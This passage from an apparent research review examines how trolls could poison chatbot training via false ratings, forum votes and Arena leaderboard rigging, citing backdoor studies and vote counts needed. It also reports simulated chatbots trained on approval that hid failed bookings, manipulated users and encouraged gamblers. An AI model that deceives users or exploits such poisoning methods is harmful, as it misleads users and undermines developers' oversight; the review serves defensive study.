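Dilution by honest data probably explains much of this. Many honest conversations contain "please", and they teach the model to answer normally after it, but hardly any contain "SUDO", so little honest data offsets the attacker's. A troll could type a strange phrase into prompts and rate the replies, but the planted behaviour would then appear mainly for people who type the same phrase. The attack that needs the fewest hostile ratings therefore affects the fewest people, unless the trolls can get others to use the phrase.

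*PoisonBench* also varied the poisoning ratio from 0.01% to 5%. The fitted equations behind its log-linear relationship show that each equal increase in the ratio multiplies the frequency of the planted name by the same factor. For Llama 3 8B and Tesla, the equation gives these frequencies:

| Poisoning ratio | Predicted frequency of "Tesla" |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.06% |
| 0.1% | 0.07% |
| 1% | 0.25% |
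| 3% | 4.5% |
| 5% | 79% |

On this curve, a small amount of poison has almost no effect, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that even a minimal amount can substantially alter a model. The equations also cast doubt on the 0.4% cut-off estimated earlier for false headlines, because that estimate assumed that each halving of the ratio reduces the effect by the same amount. But the equations are only a rough guide, since for some combinations of model and name they predict a frequency above 100% at a ratio of 5%.

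### What later studies added

Since 2025, several teams have looked for the smallest attack that works. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) studies an annotator who knows the whole dataset but can change only the judgements. A typical reward model summarises each reply as a few thousand numbers before scoring it. If the dataset has many more comparisons than that, different sets of false judgements will produce the same reward model, so the annotator can use the smallest set.

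They applied this to the attack from *RLHFPoison*, which reversed 5% of the judgements to get longer replies. Their method needed 20% to 30% fewer reversals on a dataset of 160,800 comparisons, and 8% to 13% fewer on one of 73,907. The attack sometimes became weaker, though. On the larger dataset, for example, Llama 2 7B's replies grew by 87% instead of 108%. Even at best, an attacker who could see all of that dataset and calculate which judgements to change still had to reverse about 5,600 of them, or 3.5% of the total.

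Attackers who must add new comparisons may have a harder task than those who can reverse existing ones. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) analysed how many comparisons an attacker must add to make training produce a chosen model. According to Yang and colleagues, the paper proved that this number must grow in proportion to the size of the original dataset. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) contrasts this with reversals, where a small, well-chosen subset can be enough.

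The difference arises partly because a reversal removes an honest judgement as well as adding a false one. In the example of the two medicines, reversing 60 of the 160 approvals would bring the correct answer down to 50% approval, while doing the same by adding downvotes would take 120 of them. Trolls can only add ratings, so the result about added comparisons fits them better. However, that result concerns an attacker who wants to dictate the model's behaviour as a whole. The number of ratings needed may not grow in the same way for a troll who only wants to change one obscure answer.

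Poisoned preferences may also affect how a model ranks prepared replies more than what it writes. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) poisoned 10% of the comparisons in DPO training so that models would express negative opinions of AI whenever it came up. The models learned to rank the poisoned replies in the training data above the alternatives, but this preference carried over only partly to what they wrote for new prompts. Hillel and colleagues found a similar gap between multiple-choice and free-form answers. An attacker who measures only how a model ranks replies may therefore underestimate how many ratings it takes to change what the model writes.

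### Do 250 documents settle the question?

The best-known evidence against dilution comes from pretraining, the first stage of a model's training. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They inserted documents into the training data that contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish, to teach the models to write gibberish after the trigger.

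With 250 such documents, the attack worked on every size of model, even though the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-weight model, they made up 0.00016% of the training text. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The team repeated each run with three random starting points, so a single lucky run is unlikely to explain the result.

Souly and colleagues found much the same when they fine-tuned finished models, a stage closer to where ratings are used. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Raising the number of harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. They got a similar result with GPT-3.5 Turbo, using OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. They conclude that researchers should measure poisoning by the number of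 bad examples rather than their percentage, and Hillel and colleagues argue the same for ratings.

250 false ratings might not be enough. In Souly and colleagues' study, the attacker wrote the poisoned documents, which averaged 1,680 tokens in the main experiment. A rating carries only one bit of information, up or down, about text that the chatbot wrote. In pretraining, the model also learns to reproduce the attacker's text directly, whereas a rating may first have to change a reward model, which must then change the chatbot.

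The clean data in these experiments also contained little that could counteract the attack. Ordinary documents wouldn't contain the trigger string, so adding more of them couldn't teach the model to respond differently to it. In the fine-tuning test, the team increased the number of harmless instructions a hundredfold, but these had nothing to do with harmful requests. The team always included equal numbers of proper refusals and poisoned examples, so it couldn't measure whether extra refusals would have protected the model.

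These results are therefore compatible with the example of the two medicines. A fixed number of bad examples can be enough when the dataset has no honest examples on the same point, however large the rest of it is. This might apply to a nonsense phrase or an invented animal, but we can infer little from it about a question that helpers rate thousands of times. To test such a case, a team could plant the same false claim with a fixed number of ratings and separately increase the number of honest ratings about that claim and about everything else.

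Souly and colleagues tested only a few narrow behaviours and didn't check whether the effects would survive a company's full safety training. Further training on clean text slowly weakened one of their attacks. False ratings enter training later than pretraining documents, so less training follows to undo their effects in that version of the chatbot. But if the company builds its next version from an earlier model and leaves those ratings out, the trolls have to start again.

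### What raises the price in practice

If trolls need a fixed number of their ratings in the training set, training on a random tenth of all ratings means they must submit ten times as many. But if they only need to outnumber the helpers on one question, sampling barely affects them. It would reduce the 200 honest ratings about the two medicines to about 20 and the 300 false ones to about 30, and approval would still be about 32%.

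Sampling protects a rare question better if the company limits how many ratings it takes from each person. If it counts only one rating per account for each question, 300 downvotes require 300 accounts. This rule discards few of the helpers' ratings, because few people ask the same question repeatedly. The trolls could try rewording the question, so the company would have to recognise different versions of it.

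The way a company converts clicks into training data can matter even more. Under the rules of Meta's trial, 300 downvotes would have had no more effect than 300 unrated messages, and false hearts would have worked far better. A troll who doesn't know the company's rules could easily spend weeks clicking a button that has no effect.

The trolls don't know the training dates either. If a company trains once a year on the ratings from a single month, a campaign in the wrong month achieves nothing, and trolls must keep going for twelve months to be sure of reaching the training set. They also can't easily use the results of one attempt to improve the next. A company that retrains every few hours, as Cursor does, lets attackers test their methods more often.

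Even ratings that reach the training set are usually weighed against other reward signals. The heavier version of Meta's trial gave hearts a weight of 0.3 and helpfulness a weight of 0.7. With those weights, if trolls give a false answer an advantage of 0.4 on hearts but the correct answer leads by 0.2 on helpfulness, the false answer gains 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 and loses 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, so the correct answer still scores higher overall.

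A trusted second signal also helped in *Best-of-Venom*. An unpoisoned reward model, used to choose among the poisoned chatbot's replies, selected few of the planted ones until they made up most of what the chatbot wrote. But this protection works only if the second signal scores the answers differently. If the helpfulness model gives the correct and false answers about the two medicines the same score, even a small weight on users' ratings will decide between them.

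## Can votes on forums and public leaderboards be manipulated to the same end?

Trolls could corrupt a chatbot's training data without using its rating buttons, because developers can also train on votes cast elsewhere. Researchers have turned Reddit upvotes into preference data, and a public leaderboard shares votes on chatbots' replies with developers. Simulations suggest that trolls could distort a leaderboard's rankings with a few hundred to a few thousand votes, but there seems to be no confirmed case of trolls changing a chatbot through forum or leaderboard votes.

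### How upvotes become training data

Stanford's Human Preferences dataset (SHP) contains 385,000 preferences from Reddit in 18 subject areas, from cooking to legal advice. Each example has a question and two comments that answer it, and the comments' scores show which one Reddit's users preferred. A developer can use these pairs to train a reward model or to train a chatbot directly with DPO. Stanford NLP's *SHP-2* adds pairs from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and has more than a million examples. *Awesome LLM Human Preference Datasets* lists another collection of 270,000 questions, answers and scores from three Reddit forums.

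A comment's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes. Early comments have longer to collect votes, so SHP includes a pair of comments only if the later one has the higher score. It also requires a score of at least 10 for the post and at least 2 for each comment, and excludes comments by moderators, deleted users and the person who asked the question. A Reddit comment starts with one point from its author, so a troll can raise their own comment to the minimum of 2 by upvoting it from a second account.

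### What a brigade would have to do

Suppose a correct answer has 40 points, and a wrong answer posted an hour later has 5. SHP would leave this pair out, because the correct answer may be ahead only because it was posted first. A brigade, or group that coordinates its votes, could turn the pair into a false preference for the wrong answer. If 18 people each upvoted the wrong answer and downvoted the correct one, the wrong answer would lead 23 to 22.

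If the correct answer had come later, the same brigade could only remove the pair from the dataset, because SHP never labels the earlier comment as preferred. To plant a false preference, the trolls therefore need a bad comment posted after the correct answer. They can write this comment themselves, whereas they can't write a chatbot's reply. If the comment overtakes eight earlier answers in votes, it can produce eight false pairs.

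Eight pairs are only 0.002% of SHP, so they would matter mainly on a subject that few other pairs cover. Nobody appears to have documented a brigade that set out to corrupt a training set. But people brigade forums for other reasons, such as politics or a grudge, and the resulting scores can end up in a dataset by accident.

### How one early vote attracts others

Forum users can usually see a comment's current score, so a false vote can influence honest ones. Muchnik, Taylor and Aral (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, tested this on a news site where users voted on each other's comments. They gave randomly chosen comments a fake upvote or downvote at the start and compared them with comments they left alone. The experiment ran for five months and covered 101,281 comments, according to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*. Aral compared the site to Reddit but couldn't name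 it for legal reasons.

The fake upvote made the first person who saw the comment 32% more likely to upvote it in relative terms, so a 5% chance would become 6.6%. The effect accumulated, and these comments ended with ratings 25% higher on average. Later users tended to correct fake downvotes, so those didn't have the opposite effect.

Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, describes the result as path dependence, meaning that a comment's final score depends partly on which votes came first. For a comment that would otherwise have ended with 40 points, a 25% increase from one early vote is 10 points. The real gain could be much smaller, because 25% is an average that may not hold for popular comments. The experiment also added only one vote to each comment, so it can't show whether ten fake votes have ten times the effect.

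The brigade in the example would probably do better to upvote the wrong answer soon after it's posted than to downvote the correct one. SHP's timing rule wouldn't prevent this, because it removes the advantage of commenting early, but trolls can upvote a late comment within a minute after it appears.

Herding also varied by topic and by whether users were looking at the opinions of friends or enemies. A forum can reduce herding by hiding the scores of new comments, as Reddit lets its moderators do. Thumbs ratings on a chatbot avoid the problem because users don't see how other people rated the reply, so a troll who clicks thumbs-up adds one rating without influencing anyone else's.

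### What moderators can undo

Moderators can delete a brigaded comment, and the site's staff can cancel the votes and suspend the accounts behind them. This protects a dataset only if it happens before someone copies the forum. SHP contains posts from before 2023, so neither new votes nor a clean-up of the forum would change it now. To correct it, its publisher would have to release a new version, and every developer who had used the old version would have to retrain with the new one.

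Trolls can also influence a chatbot's answers by planting text on the web for it to find. Many chatbots search the web before they reply and add passages from the results to the conversation. Marketplace, an American radio programme, cites a researcher who invented a deodorant brand and got ChatGPT to recommend it over real products. Planted text can work as soon as a search finds it and stops working when the page disappears. Upvotes might make the text easier to find, but they don't change the model's weights in this case.

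Forum users have sometimes judged AI accounts without knowing it. In 2024 and 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich had language models post on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind. The researchers counted deltas to measure how persuasive the models were, and they trained one version on earlier comments that had earned deltas. Users could have distorted both the training and the results by awarding false deltas, but nobody is known to have awarded any for that purpose.

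### How Arena scores a model

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and now just Arena, is the best-known leaderboard for chatbots. A visitor types a prompt, reads replies from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the models' names. It turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which reward models also use, except that each score belongs to a whole model instead of one reply:

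P(A beats B) = 1 / ( 1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400) )

A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

The top models on Arena's leaderboard have close scores. The Chinese technology site IT之家 published the table for October 12–18, 2026 in *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon led with 1525 points, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 1507. That 18-point gap means Gemini would win about 52.6% of battles between the two. Only 13 points separated second place from tenth, so manipulation that shifted a model's score by a few points could move it several places.

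A vote can also change the position of a model that took no part in the battle. Suppose models A and B have never faced each other, but each has won 60 of its 100 battles against a third model, C. A and B are then tied, each rated about 70 points above C, because 400 × log₁₀(60/40) ≈ 70. If a supporter of A then votes for C over B 20 times, B and C have 60 wins each against one another. B falls to C's level, and A leads B by about 70 points.

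### Recognising an anonymous model

A troll who wants to promote a particular model has to recognise it before voting. Asking for its name is little use on Arena, which discards votes if a reply contains a model's name. But models tend to word their answers differently, and voters choose the prompt, so a troll can study each model's answers to the same prompt beforehand.

In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), Huang, Nasr and colleagues tested whether a model can be recognised from its replies, using 22 models. They trained simple classifiers that counted the words in a reply. With well-chosen prompts, these could tell the target from other models with more than 95% accuracy in most cases. Recognition was less reliable in *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026), where Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues tried to identify the models behind replies from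 Arena's past conversations. For models with public weights, they picked the candidate most likely to produce the exact reply, which gave over 80% precision. They couldn't calculate this likelihood for private models, so they compared the reply with a new one from each candidate, which gave only about 40% to 50% precision.

### How many votes move a rank

Huang and colleagues then used about 1.7 million real votes from Chatbot Arena to simulate an attack. Their attacker recognised the target model 95% of the time, voted for it when it appeared and otherwise didn't vote. The table shows how much work some of the moves in rank took.

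| Move | False votes | Prompts sent |
|---|---|---|
| 5th to 4th place | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st place | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th place | 381 | 24,000 |

Huang and colleagues write that moving a model by one place takes fewer than 1,000 votes. They simulated eight such moves among the top five models, and six took fewer than 1,000, but the other two took 1,236 and 3,125. The moves took far more prompts than votes because the target model rarely came up.

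The attacker can waste fewer prompts by voting in every battle, as the example with A, B and C suggests. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, using a similar collection of 1.7 million votes. In 20,000 new battles, an attacker who tried to influence only the target's own battles raised it by about four places on average, while one who also voted strategically in the other battles raised it by about ten. The target rose by five or six places even when it never appeared.

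In these tests, the attacker knew which models were in each battle. In a more realistic test with 25 models, a classifier had to guess which ones were in each battle, and the average gain fell to three to five places. Min and colleagues claim that hundreds of false votes can improve a model's rank, but the ten-place gains required 20,000. Adding up to 100,000 honest votes made a difference of no more than about one place, but this was a mild test of dilution because it increased the total number of votes by only about 6%.

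Arena's text leaderboard now has more than 5 million votes. Fleisig and colleagues worked with about 100,000 and found that fewer than 2,000 false votes could raise a model two or three places. The number of false votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the total number of votes, so the same gain on Arena would take up to 100,000.

How easily trolls can move a new model's score may depend more on the model's own vote count than on the site's total. Claude Opus 5.5 had 6,272 votes in the October table. If it had won half of them against opponents of equal strength, about 340 false wins would have added the 18 points it needed to catch Gemini. A model with 84,095 votes, the most in the top ten, would have needed about 4,600 to gain as much. LMArena's leaderboard policy (2025) also gives more battles to models with high or uncertain scores, so a strong new model is easier for trolls to find.

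Researchers at MIT and IBM looked for the votes whose removal would most change a ranking, according to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*. Removing just two of the 57,477 votes in a set of Chatbot Arena data changed which model ranked first. In those two votes, the leader, an OpenAI model, had lost to the models in 43rd and 45th place. A troll can't delete other people's votes or search them for the most useful ones, so this doesn't mean that two false votes would usually be enough.

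### Manipulation without false votes

An attacker can also change a ranking by choosing the prompts and then voting honestly. If a model is unusually good at Hungarian, its supporters can ask every question in Hungarian and pick the better reply each time. Fleisig and colleagues simulated this by adding up to 10,000 battles in the language where each model did best. One small Llama model rose from 38th place to 23rd when the added battles were in Croatian.

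Some of that gain may be luck. The added battles were copies of old ones, and a language needed only 20 battles to qualify. With about 40 languages to choose from, a model will have had a lucky run in at least one, and copying that run thousands of times makes it look like a real strength. The advantage might shrink or vanish in new battles. A fairer simulation would choose the language from one half of the data and take the added battles from the other.

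Companies that submit models can also change the order of the existing ones by adding more models. Some models rose by as many as 15 places after ten copies were added of another model that usually lost to them but beat their rivals. When this was combined with chosen prompts, the largest gain was 45 places. Few trolls could do this, since they would first have to get the site to list their models.

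### Which defences have researchers tested?

Huang and colleagues estimated that, without any defences, an attack would cost about $440, nearly all of it for training the classifier. Logins and limits on each account would force the attacker to obtain many accounts. A CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop automated programs, would add a cost to every action.

The site could also ignore votes on prompts that someone has used before, so the attacker would have to spend about $2.20 on each new prompt. Moving from fifth place to fourth would then cost about $40,000 if each of the 18,000 prompts had to be new, but only about $700 if the attacker could repeat a prompt until it led to a vote. The site would therefore need to track every prompt, including those that didn't lead to a vote.

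Checks on voting patterns worked against careless attackers. Min and colleagues simulated a rule that suspended anyone who made the same choice many times in a row, and it removed 80% of the gain for an attacker who kept abstaining. Statistical tests also caught attackers who voted at random in battles that didn't include the target model, but missed those who followed the public rankings in those battles. Huang and colleagues suggest publishing slightly inaccurate ratings to expose anyone who copies them, though this would also make the leaderboard less useful to everyone else.

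Another defence discards votes for a model that would probably lose, based on the ratings. In the strictest version Min and colleagues tested, the best attacks still gained six or seven places, compared with nine or ten without the filter. The filter would also discard honest votes whenever a weak model gave the better answer, and it could delay an underrated model's rise.

These checks don't help against chosen prompts, because people still vote honestly. Fleisig and colleagues propose grouping similar prompts and weighting the groups equally, so that a thousand extra questions in Croatian would count for little. They also tested a formula meant to counter added copies of models by giving less weight to wins by low-ranked models. It cut the largest gain from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81.

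### What Arena's operator has replied

Huang and colleagues reported the weakness to Chatbot Arena in August 2024 and worked with its developers on defences. The site already had bot protection, limits on use and a way of detecting malicious users, and it was adding CAPTCHAs and logins. The operator wrote in a note in the paper that it knew of no attempts to manipulate the leaderboard.

People have a financial motive to try. Mousterou (2025) pointed out that the betting site Polymarket was using the leaderboard to settle bets on which company would have the top model at the end of January. A Reddit user claimed to have manipulated the rankings and made thousands of dollars on such bets. The operator disputed that the attack had worked, and no independent evidence has settled the matter.

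The 2025 and 2026 studies all used old votes, partly because an attack on the live site would have damaged a ranking that people rely on. They can show that the scoring method is vulnerable, but not how many false votes would get past Arena's current defences, so the operator would need a live test to find out. It could hire testers to attack the site and remove their votes before updating the ratings.

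### From Arena's votes to a chatbot's training

Votes on LMArena can be used directly in training. According to its policy, LMArena publishes some of its data and gives developers conversations from tests of their unreleased models to help improve those models. A vote comes with a prompt, a preferred reply and a rejected one, so it can serve as a training pair for DPO.

A troll can try to corrupt this data by voting for the worse reply, without having to recognise any models. But if the site released 100,000 of its 5 million votes at random, the troll would have to cast about 5,000 to get 100 into the release. Those 100 would also have to concern the same subject to have much chance of changing a model trained on the data.

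Researchers from Cohere Labs, Princeton and MIT found that training a model on more Arena data improved its results on a related test but slightly worsened its results on some others, according to The Decoder's *Popular AI benchmark LMArena allegedly favors large providers, study claims*. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objected that the related test has only 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as the judge, so the gain may not carry over to Arena itself. The experiment used ordinary Arena data, so it didn't test the effect of false votes.

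Votes can also influence which version of a model a company releases. Meta tested at least 27 versions privately on LMArena before it released Llama 4, and LMArena says that helping companies find their best models is a benefit of the site. It collects at least 1,000 votes on a private version unless the company withdraws it sooner. If one version won 520 of 1,000 battles and another won 500, adding 42 false wins would put the second ahead. With so few votes, luck could easily have the same effect. Trolls would also struggle to recognise an unreleased version, because they couldn't study its replies beforehand.

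Choosing the best of many versions inflates the winner's score even without trolls. The researchers estimated that a company could gain about 100 points by testing ten nearly identical versions. LMArena replied that this figure came from an unrealistic simulation. It put the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the gain would disappear as new votes came in. But 11 points is slightly more than the gap between second and eighth place in October 2026, so even a gain of that size could temporarily raise a model's rank by several places.

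Meta went further and submitted a version of Llama 4 that it had tuned to please Arena's voters. This version came second, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, but the version Meta released to the public lacked its expressive, emoji-filled style and did much worse. Voters' taste can shape a model even when they vote honestly. If trolls could make another style appear popular, a company that tuned its models for the leaderboard might copy it too.

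## Can honest ratings do the same damage?

Honest ratings can also make a chatbot harmful, at least in simulations, and there are signs of the same problem in real conversations. A developer who removed every troll would still be training on what users like at the moment they click, and people sometimes like replies that are false or bad for them. These ratings can be harder to correct than hostile ones. Collecting more ratings from honest users can outweigh the trolls, but it won't cancel out a weakness for flattery that those users share.

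### Training a chatbot to win approval

Williams and colleagues tested what a chatbot learns when users' approval is its only reward. They started with Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model whose safety training made it behave well in nearly all their tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote roughly 128,000 opening situations, and other language models played the users.

| Setting | What earned approval | What the chatbot learned |
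|---|---|---|
| A user tells a "therapist" about a temptation, such as gambling or theft | Support for giving in | To encourage the user, sometimes with practical advice |
| A user wants to book a flight or a table, but the booking tool fails out of sight | Not mentioning the failure | To claim success, talk the user out of booking, or carry on as if nothing had happened |
| A user asks whether to try something risky | The user trying it and enjoying it | To leave out the risks |
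| A user's political question reveals an opinion | Agreement | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The model playing the user rated each reply from 1 to 10. Real users give only an occasional thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and such models were bad at imitating this, so the team derived the thumbs from the scores. It treated the top sixteenth of conversations as liked and the bottom sixteenth as disliked, and ignored the rest. It trained the chatbot on the liked and disliked conversations with KTO, collected new conversations with the new version, and repeated the cycle until the scores stopped rising.

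Picking only the conversations with extreme ratings can make a rare fault common. Suppose the chatbot mildly encourages a gambler in 5% of conversations, and users rate those conversations highest. If the top sixteenth (6.25%) of all conversations become the positive examples, 80% of those examples will contain the encouragement. The next version will encourage gamblers more often and sometimes more strongly, and its strongest encouragement will be the most likely to be picked for the next round of training.

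The harmful behaviour appeared within a few cycles and then became more extreme. One simulated user, a pharmacist addicted to lottery tickets, was thinking of taking medication from work to sell. The trained chatbot praised the plan as clever and told her she was only borrowing against her future winnings. Training also made Google's Gemma 2 models more harmful, including one with 27 billion weights, so the result wasn't limited to Llama.

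Williams and colleagues had one trained model write out its reasoning before replying, and the reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. They call this motivated reasoning, but they caution that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrives at a reply.

### A weakness in 2% of users was enough

Many real people would disapprove of a therapist who encouraged a relapse, so the team mixed two kinds of simulated user in the therapy setting. "Gameable" users had descriptions suggesting that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and they approved of replies that validated their harmful plans. The other users had descriptions suggesting independence, and they approved of more responsible advice.

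When only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot still learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users, while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. Ratings from the other 98% didn't prevent this, because the chatbot earned the most approval by telling the two groups apart and treating them differently. Selecting the extremes for training may also have contributed. If the top sixteenth was chosen from all the conversations together, the 2% could have supplied almost a third of the positive examples.

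The chatbot could identify gullible users without reading a description of them as gullible. In further tests, where half the users were gameable, Williams and colleagues removed those descriptions and made gameable users fond of red and the others fond of blue. The chatbot learned to tell them apart by colour, and did so faster than it had from the descriptions. In another test, both groups began with identical situations, so the chatbot could distinguish them only by how they reacted during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and in 20% of conversations with the others, whom it mistook for gameable users.

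This resembles a backdoor in which the trigger is a type of person, except that no attacker planted it. It is also easy to miss, because standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed little change even when every user had been gameable. When 2% of users had been gameable, the therapy chatbot scored the same as the original model.

### Fixes that hid the problem or moved it

The team first tried mixing ordinary safety training into every cycle. Even when safety examples made up 75% of the data, the therapy chatbot remained almost as harmful. But its scores on the standard tests improved, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the fix had worked.

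Next, the team had GPT-4o-mini judge the liked conversations and remove any in which the chatbot had behaved harmfully. They tried a general instruction, a longer list of principles, and a five-point scale of harm, and they also tried using the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every case.

In the therapy and political settings, the judge removed most of the bad conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. In the booking setting, the judge often missed the deception, even though it had been told that the user couldn't see the error. With filtering, the chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but it began to discourage people from booking at all. It told one user who wanted tickets for an international film festival that reading subtitles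 for several films could be tiring. Users would eventually find out that a booking didn't exist, but they might never suspect that this advice was manipulative.

In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk on the same experiments, Carroll (2024) compared this to whack-a-mole because each fix left the reward for manipulation in place. He said every technique the team tried had failed, but the published results show that filtering helped in several cases. When an audience member asked whether a developer could train a model to spot gameable users and exclude their feedback, Carroll thought it might be possible, but the team hadn't tried it.

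### What the simulation leaves open

No real people took part, and Williams and colleagues designed the settings so that bad behaviour could earn approval. The booking tool always failed. In the advice setting, users who did the risky thing always had a good experience, which the researchers acknowledge is unrealistic. They argue that this matters less than it seems because the 2% result shows that only a small minority has to reward harmful replies.

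The chatbot also had an unusually simple goal, because it was rewarded only for approval. Meta combined hearts with other reward signals, and the experiment doesn't show how much a second signal would have restrained the chatbot. In three of the four settings, the model that played the user was the one the team had started training from, so the chatbot may partly have learned what earns Llama's approval.

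A 2024 study by Wen and others, cited by Williams and colleagues, offers some support from real people. It found that RLHF could make models better at convincing human evaluators that wrong answers to factual and coding questions were correct. These evaluators were also rating honestly, but they approved wrong answers because they couldn't spot the mistakes.

### Do real users reward replies that may harm them?

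In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with Claude that could leave people with false beliefs or lead them to hand over their moral judgements or personal decisions. They had Claude models classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In these conversations, Claude had most often confirmed something the user already believed, for example that government agents were following them.

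The team also found that, among conversations users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. This doesn't prove that people liked the risky part of a reply, because these conversations are concentrated in personal subjects like relationships, where people may give higher ratings whatever the chatbot writes. Sharma and colleagues add that some people may want to defer to an adviser.

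Still, a user can give a sincere rating and later change their mind. Some people sent messages that Claude had written for them, then came back to say they regretted it. One cluster of comments included the phrase "I should have listened to my own intuition". A thumbs-up given before they sent the message would record only their earlier opinion.

Other research suggests that flattering replies are often preferred in the data used for preference tuning. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) summarises a 2025 study in which Cheng and others tested 11 models. In 48% of the moral conflicts tested, the models sided with whichever party the user claimed to be. Replies that protected the user's self-image also tended to be preferred in preference datasets.

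But most sycophancy may begin before preference tuning. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. Before preference tuning, when the models had learned only from ordinary text and example replies, they already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would have afterwards. Preference tuning raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, lowered it in four, and made no difference in one.

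These results are evidence against the common view that people's preferences are the main cause of sycophancy. Users' ratings could still contribute, because the study didn't test a model trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from a live product, as OpenAI's GPT-4o update was. Training on such ratings can also strengthen sycophancy that a model already has. In the political setting that Williams and colleagues tested, the chatbot often agreed with users before any training on their approval, and it agreed even more afterwards.

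### Learning from what users write back

A developer could ignore the rating buttons and look for approval in the conversation. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tried this with two public collections of chats. LMSYS-Chat-1M came from people who were mostly testing models, and WildChat came from people who got free access to GPT models in return for sharing their conversations. In 109 conversations, the team labelled every user message after the first as praise, no feedback or one of four kinds of complaint: rephrasing the request, pointing out a mistake, correcting it, or asking for missing information.

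GPT-4o-mini then did the same job on a larger scale. When tested on the fully labelled conversations, it found only 36% of the messages the team had counted as feedback, and only 61% of the messages it flagged were feedback. The amount of feedback also depends on how it is defined. Liu and colleagues found some in the second user message of 30 out of 34 WildChat conversations. *WildFeedback* (2024), which looked for signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction, found them in only about 13% of WildChat's 148,715 conversations with more than one exchange.

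Liu and colleagues used the feedback to train two older models with 7 billion weights each, Vicuna and Mistral. In one method, they applied KTO directly to the praised and criticised replies. In the others, GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, wrote new replies for Vicuna and Mistral to imitate. The table shows the results with WildChat data on two benchmarks. MT-Bench is a set of 80 short two-part tasks, and WildBench contains longer and harder requests from real users. Higher scores are better on both.

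| Training | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| KTO on praise and complaints | 6.15 | 24.3 | 5.08 | 11.7 |
| New replies to random prompts | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| New replies to prompts that led to complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| New replies that also used the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

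KTO helped Mistral, which started out very weak, but made Vicuna slightly worse on WildBench, the harder test. With the other set of chats, Vicuna's WildBench score fell further, to 21.3. Using the content of the complaints gave the best results on short tasks, but on WildBench both models did better with new replies to random prompts. Liu and colleagues suggest that complaints often reveal a wish the user hadn't stated, so the models may have learned to guess at such wishes instead of following clear instructions. Mislabelled feedback could also have caused some of the damage. Repeating the KTO training with hand-labelled feedback would show how much it caused.

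### Is a user who praises a forbidden answer a troll?

Praise was also a problem because the prompts that led to it were slightly more toxic than random ones in both collections. When Liu and colleagues read some of these conversations, they found users praising the chatbot for answering requests it should have refused. In one example, a user jailbroke the chatbot, meaning they got it to break its safety rules, and then praised the result.

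That user may have meant harm, but the praise could still have been honest, because the chatbot had done what they asked. They may simply have been pleased, or they may have hoped to get more out of the chatbot in the same conversation, which Liu and colleagues believe is why many such users give praise. The user was a troll only if they gave the praise to mislead a system that learns from it, and we can't tell that from the conversation alone. A safety tester might have written the same words. Whatever the motive, a developer who trained on the praise would teach the next model that breaking the rules was right.

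Thumbs-down ratings are just as ambiguous, because the developer receives the same rating whatever the user's reason for giving it. Suppose a chatbot correctly tells people not to replace their blood-pressure tablets with herbal tea, and five users click thumbs-down. The first is a troll who knows the answer is right. The second wanted permission to stop taking the tablets. The third is protesting against the company's military contracts and gives every reply a thumbs-down. The fourth meant to click thumbs-up. The fifth is a nurse who thinks the answer should also have told people to see a doctor.

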